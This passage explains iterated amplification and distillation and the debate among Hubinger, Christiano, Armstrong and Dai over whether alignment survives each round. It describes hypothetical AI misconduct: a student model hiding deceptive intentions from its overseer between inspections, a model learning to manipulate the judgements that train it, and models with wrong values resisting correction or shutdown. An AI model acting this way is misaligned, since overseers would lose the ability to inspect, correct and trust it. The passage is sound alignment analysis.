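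The choice between imitation and approval affects what the induction has to cover. In the limit, imitation produces a tree of only people, while approval produces a tree in which people alternate with models trained to please them. Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that the second kind of tree is safe. The methods can be combined by having the overseer score an answer by how close it is to what the overseer would have said without seeing that answer. The tree then contains only people again, but it loses the ideas that only the student would have had.

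### The group as overseer of its successor

Christiano argues for letting the group oversee training because a person can't reliably supervise a much more capable system. But H working with many copies of the current model should be more capable than the next model, so the overseer should stay ahead as both improve. The group can be slow and expensive because the designers need it only during training.

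In the version that Hubinger describes, the overseer would supply answers and also inspect the student every time the training target changes. It would use transparency tools and search for inputs that cause failures. If it found signs of deception, the designers could stop and retrain.

This arrangement ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as the group the student learned from, but the student may still be stronger than the overseer if it has found a more efficient way to do the same work. Even a weaker student might hide its intentions if hiding them is easier than detecting them. A student that becomes deceptive between two inspections also has time to prepare for the second. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as "myopia", which means choosing each answer by a fixed standard without regard to its later effects.

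In practice, it may be more efficient to keep training one model that also helps to judge its own answers. Christiano warns that the model could learn to manipulate the judgements, which would then reward further manipulation. To avoid this, H can sometimes judge without help or consult an older copy of the model. Both precautions restore some of the separation between rounds.

### Armstrong's objection and the reply

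In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong has few objections to the distillation step and considers its success an empirical matter. But he argues that "preserving alignment" is not well defined, because an agent is usually aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, may be harmless only because it can't influence who sends messages.

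Let T(n) be the tasks that the nth model performs and P(n) the policies available to it. Armstrong accepts that designers can probably find a process with this property:

if model n is aligned on T(n) using P(n), model n+1 is aligned on T(n) using P(n).

But the scheme gives model n+1 harder tasks, T(n+1), and more options, P(n+1), which the first statement doesn't cover. This is the problem of unfamiliar inputs again, except that every round introduces new ones by design.

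Armstrong also doubts that H can keep control. In later rounds, H would depend on the models to summarise information and predict the results of each plan, and choosing which true facts to present can steer a person as effectively as lying. If H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good, distillation favours models that win H's agreement fastest. After a few more rounds, the models may be experts in manipulating H, even if none of them intended to at the start.

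Armstrong based his account mainly on an article by Ajeya Cotra. Wei Dai replied in the comments that Cotra's article doesn't mention corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's scheme. A corrigible model tries to help its user and to keep the user in control, which includes being able to correct the model or switch it off. Each round would pass on this disposition rather than a complete set of human values. A model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to resist correction, whereas a slightly imperfect corrigible model should help people find its faults. Christiano hopes that a roughly corrigible model would become more corrigible over the rounds. A model needs little understanding of people to work out that they don't want to be killed or deceived.

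Christiano later confirmed to Armstrong that by "aligned" he means that a model both behaves well at its current level and judges its more capable successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to judge the model after it. Armstrong agreed that this version of the induction is valid, but found it much less intuitive. The definition addresses the objection that a weak agent may behave well only because it lacks power, since such an agent would not qualify as aligned. But it also makes the first step far more demanding, because H has to establish that the first model will judge well through a long series of systems that nobody has seen.

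Dai also cautioned that corrigibility may be as hard to learn as values are, and that the scheme fails if H isn't trying to be corrigible. A religious fanatic in H's position, for example, would pass on something other than corrigibility.

Armstrong was more sympathetic to a limited version that would stop after perhaps ten rounds, apply safeguards specific to the resulting models, and then use those models to work on the remaining problems of alignment. With this version, the induction doesn't have to hold indefinitely, but errors still have to be caught, because with ten subquestions per question, the worst-case multiplier after ten rounds of amplification is about 11 billion.
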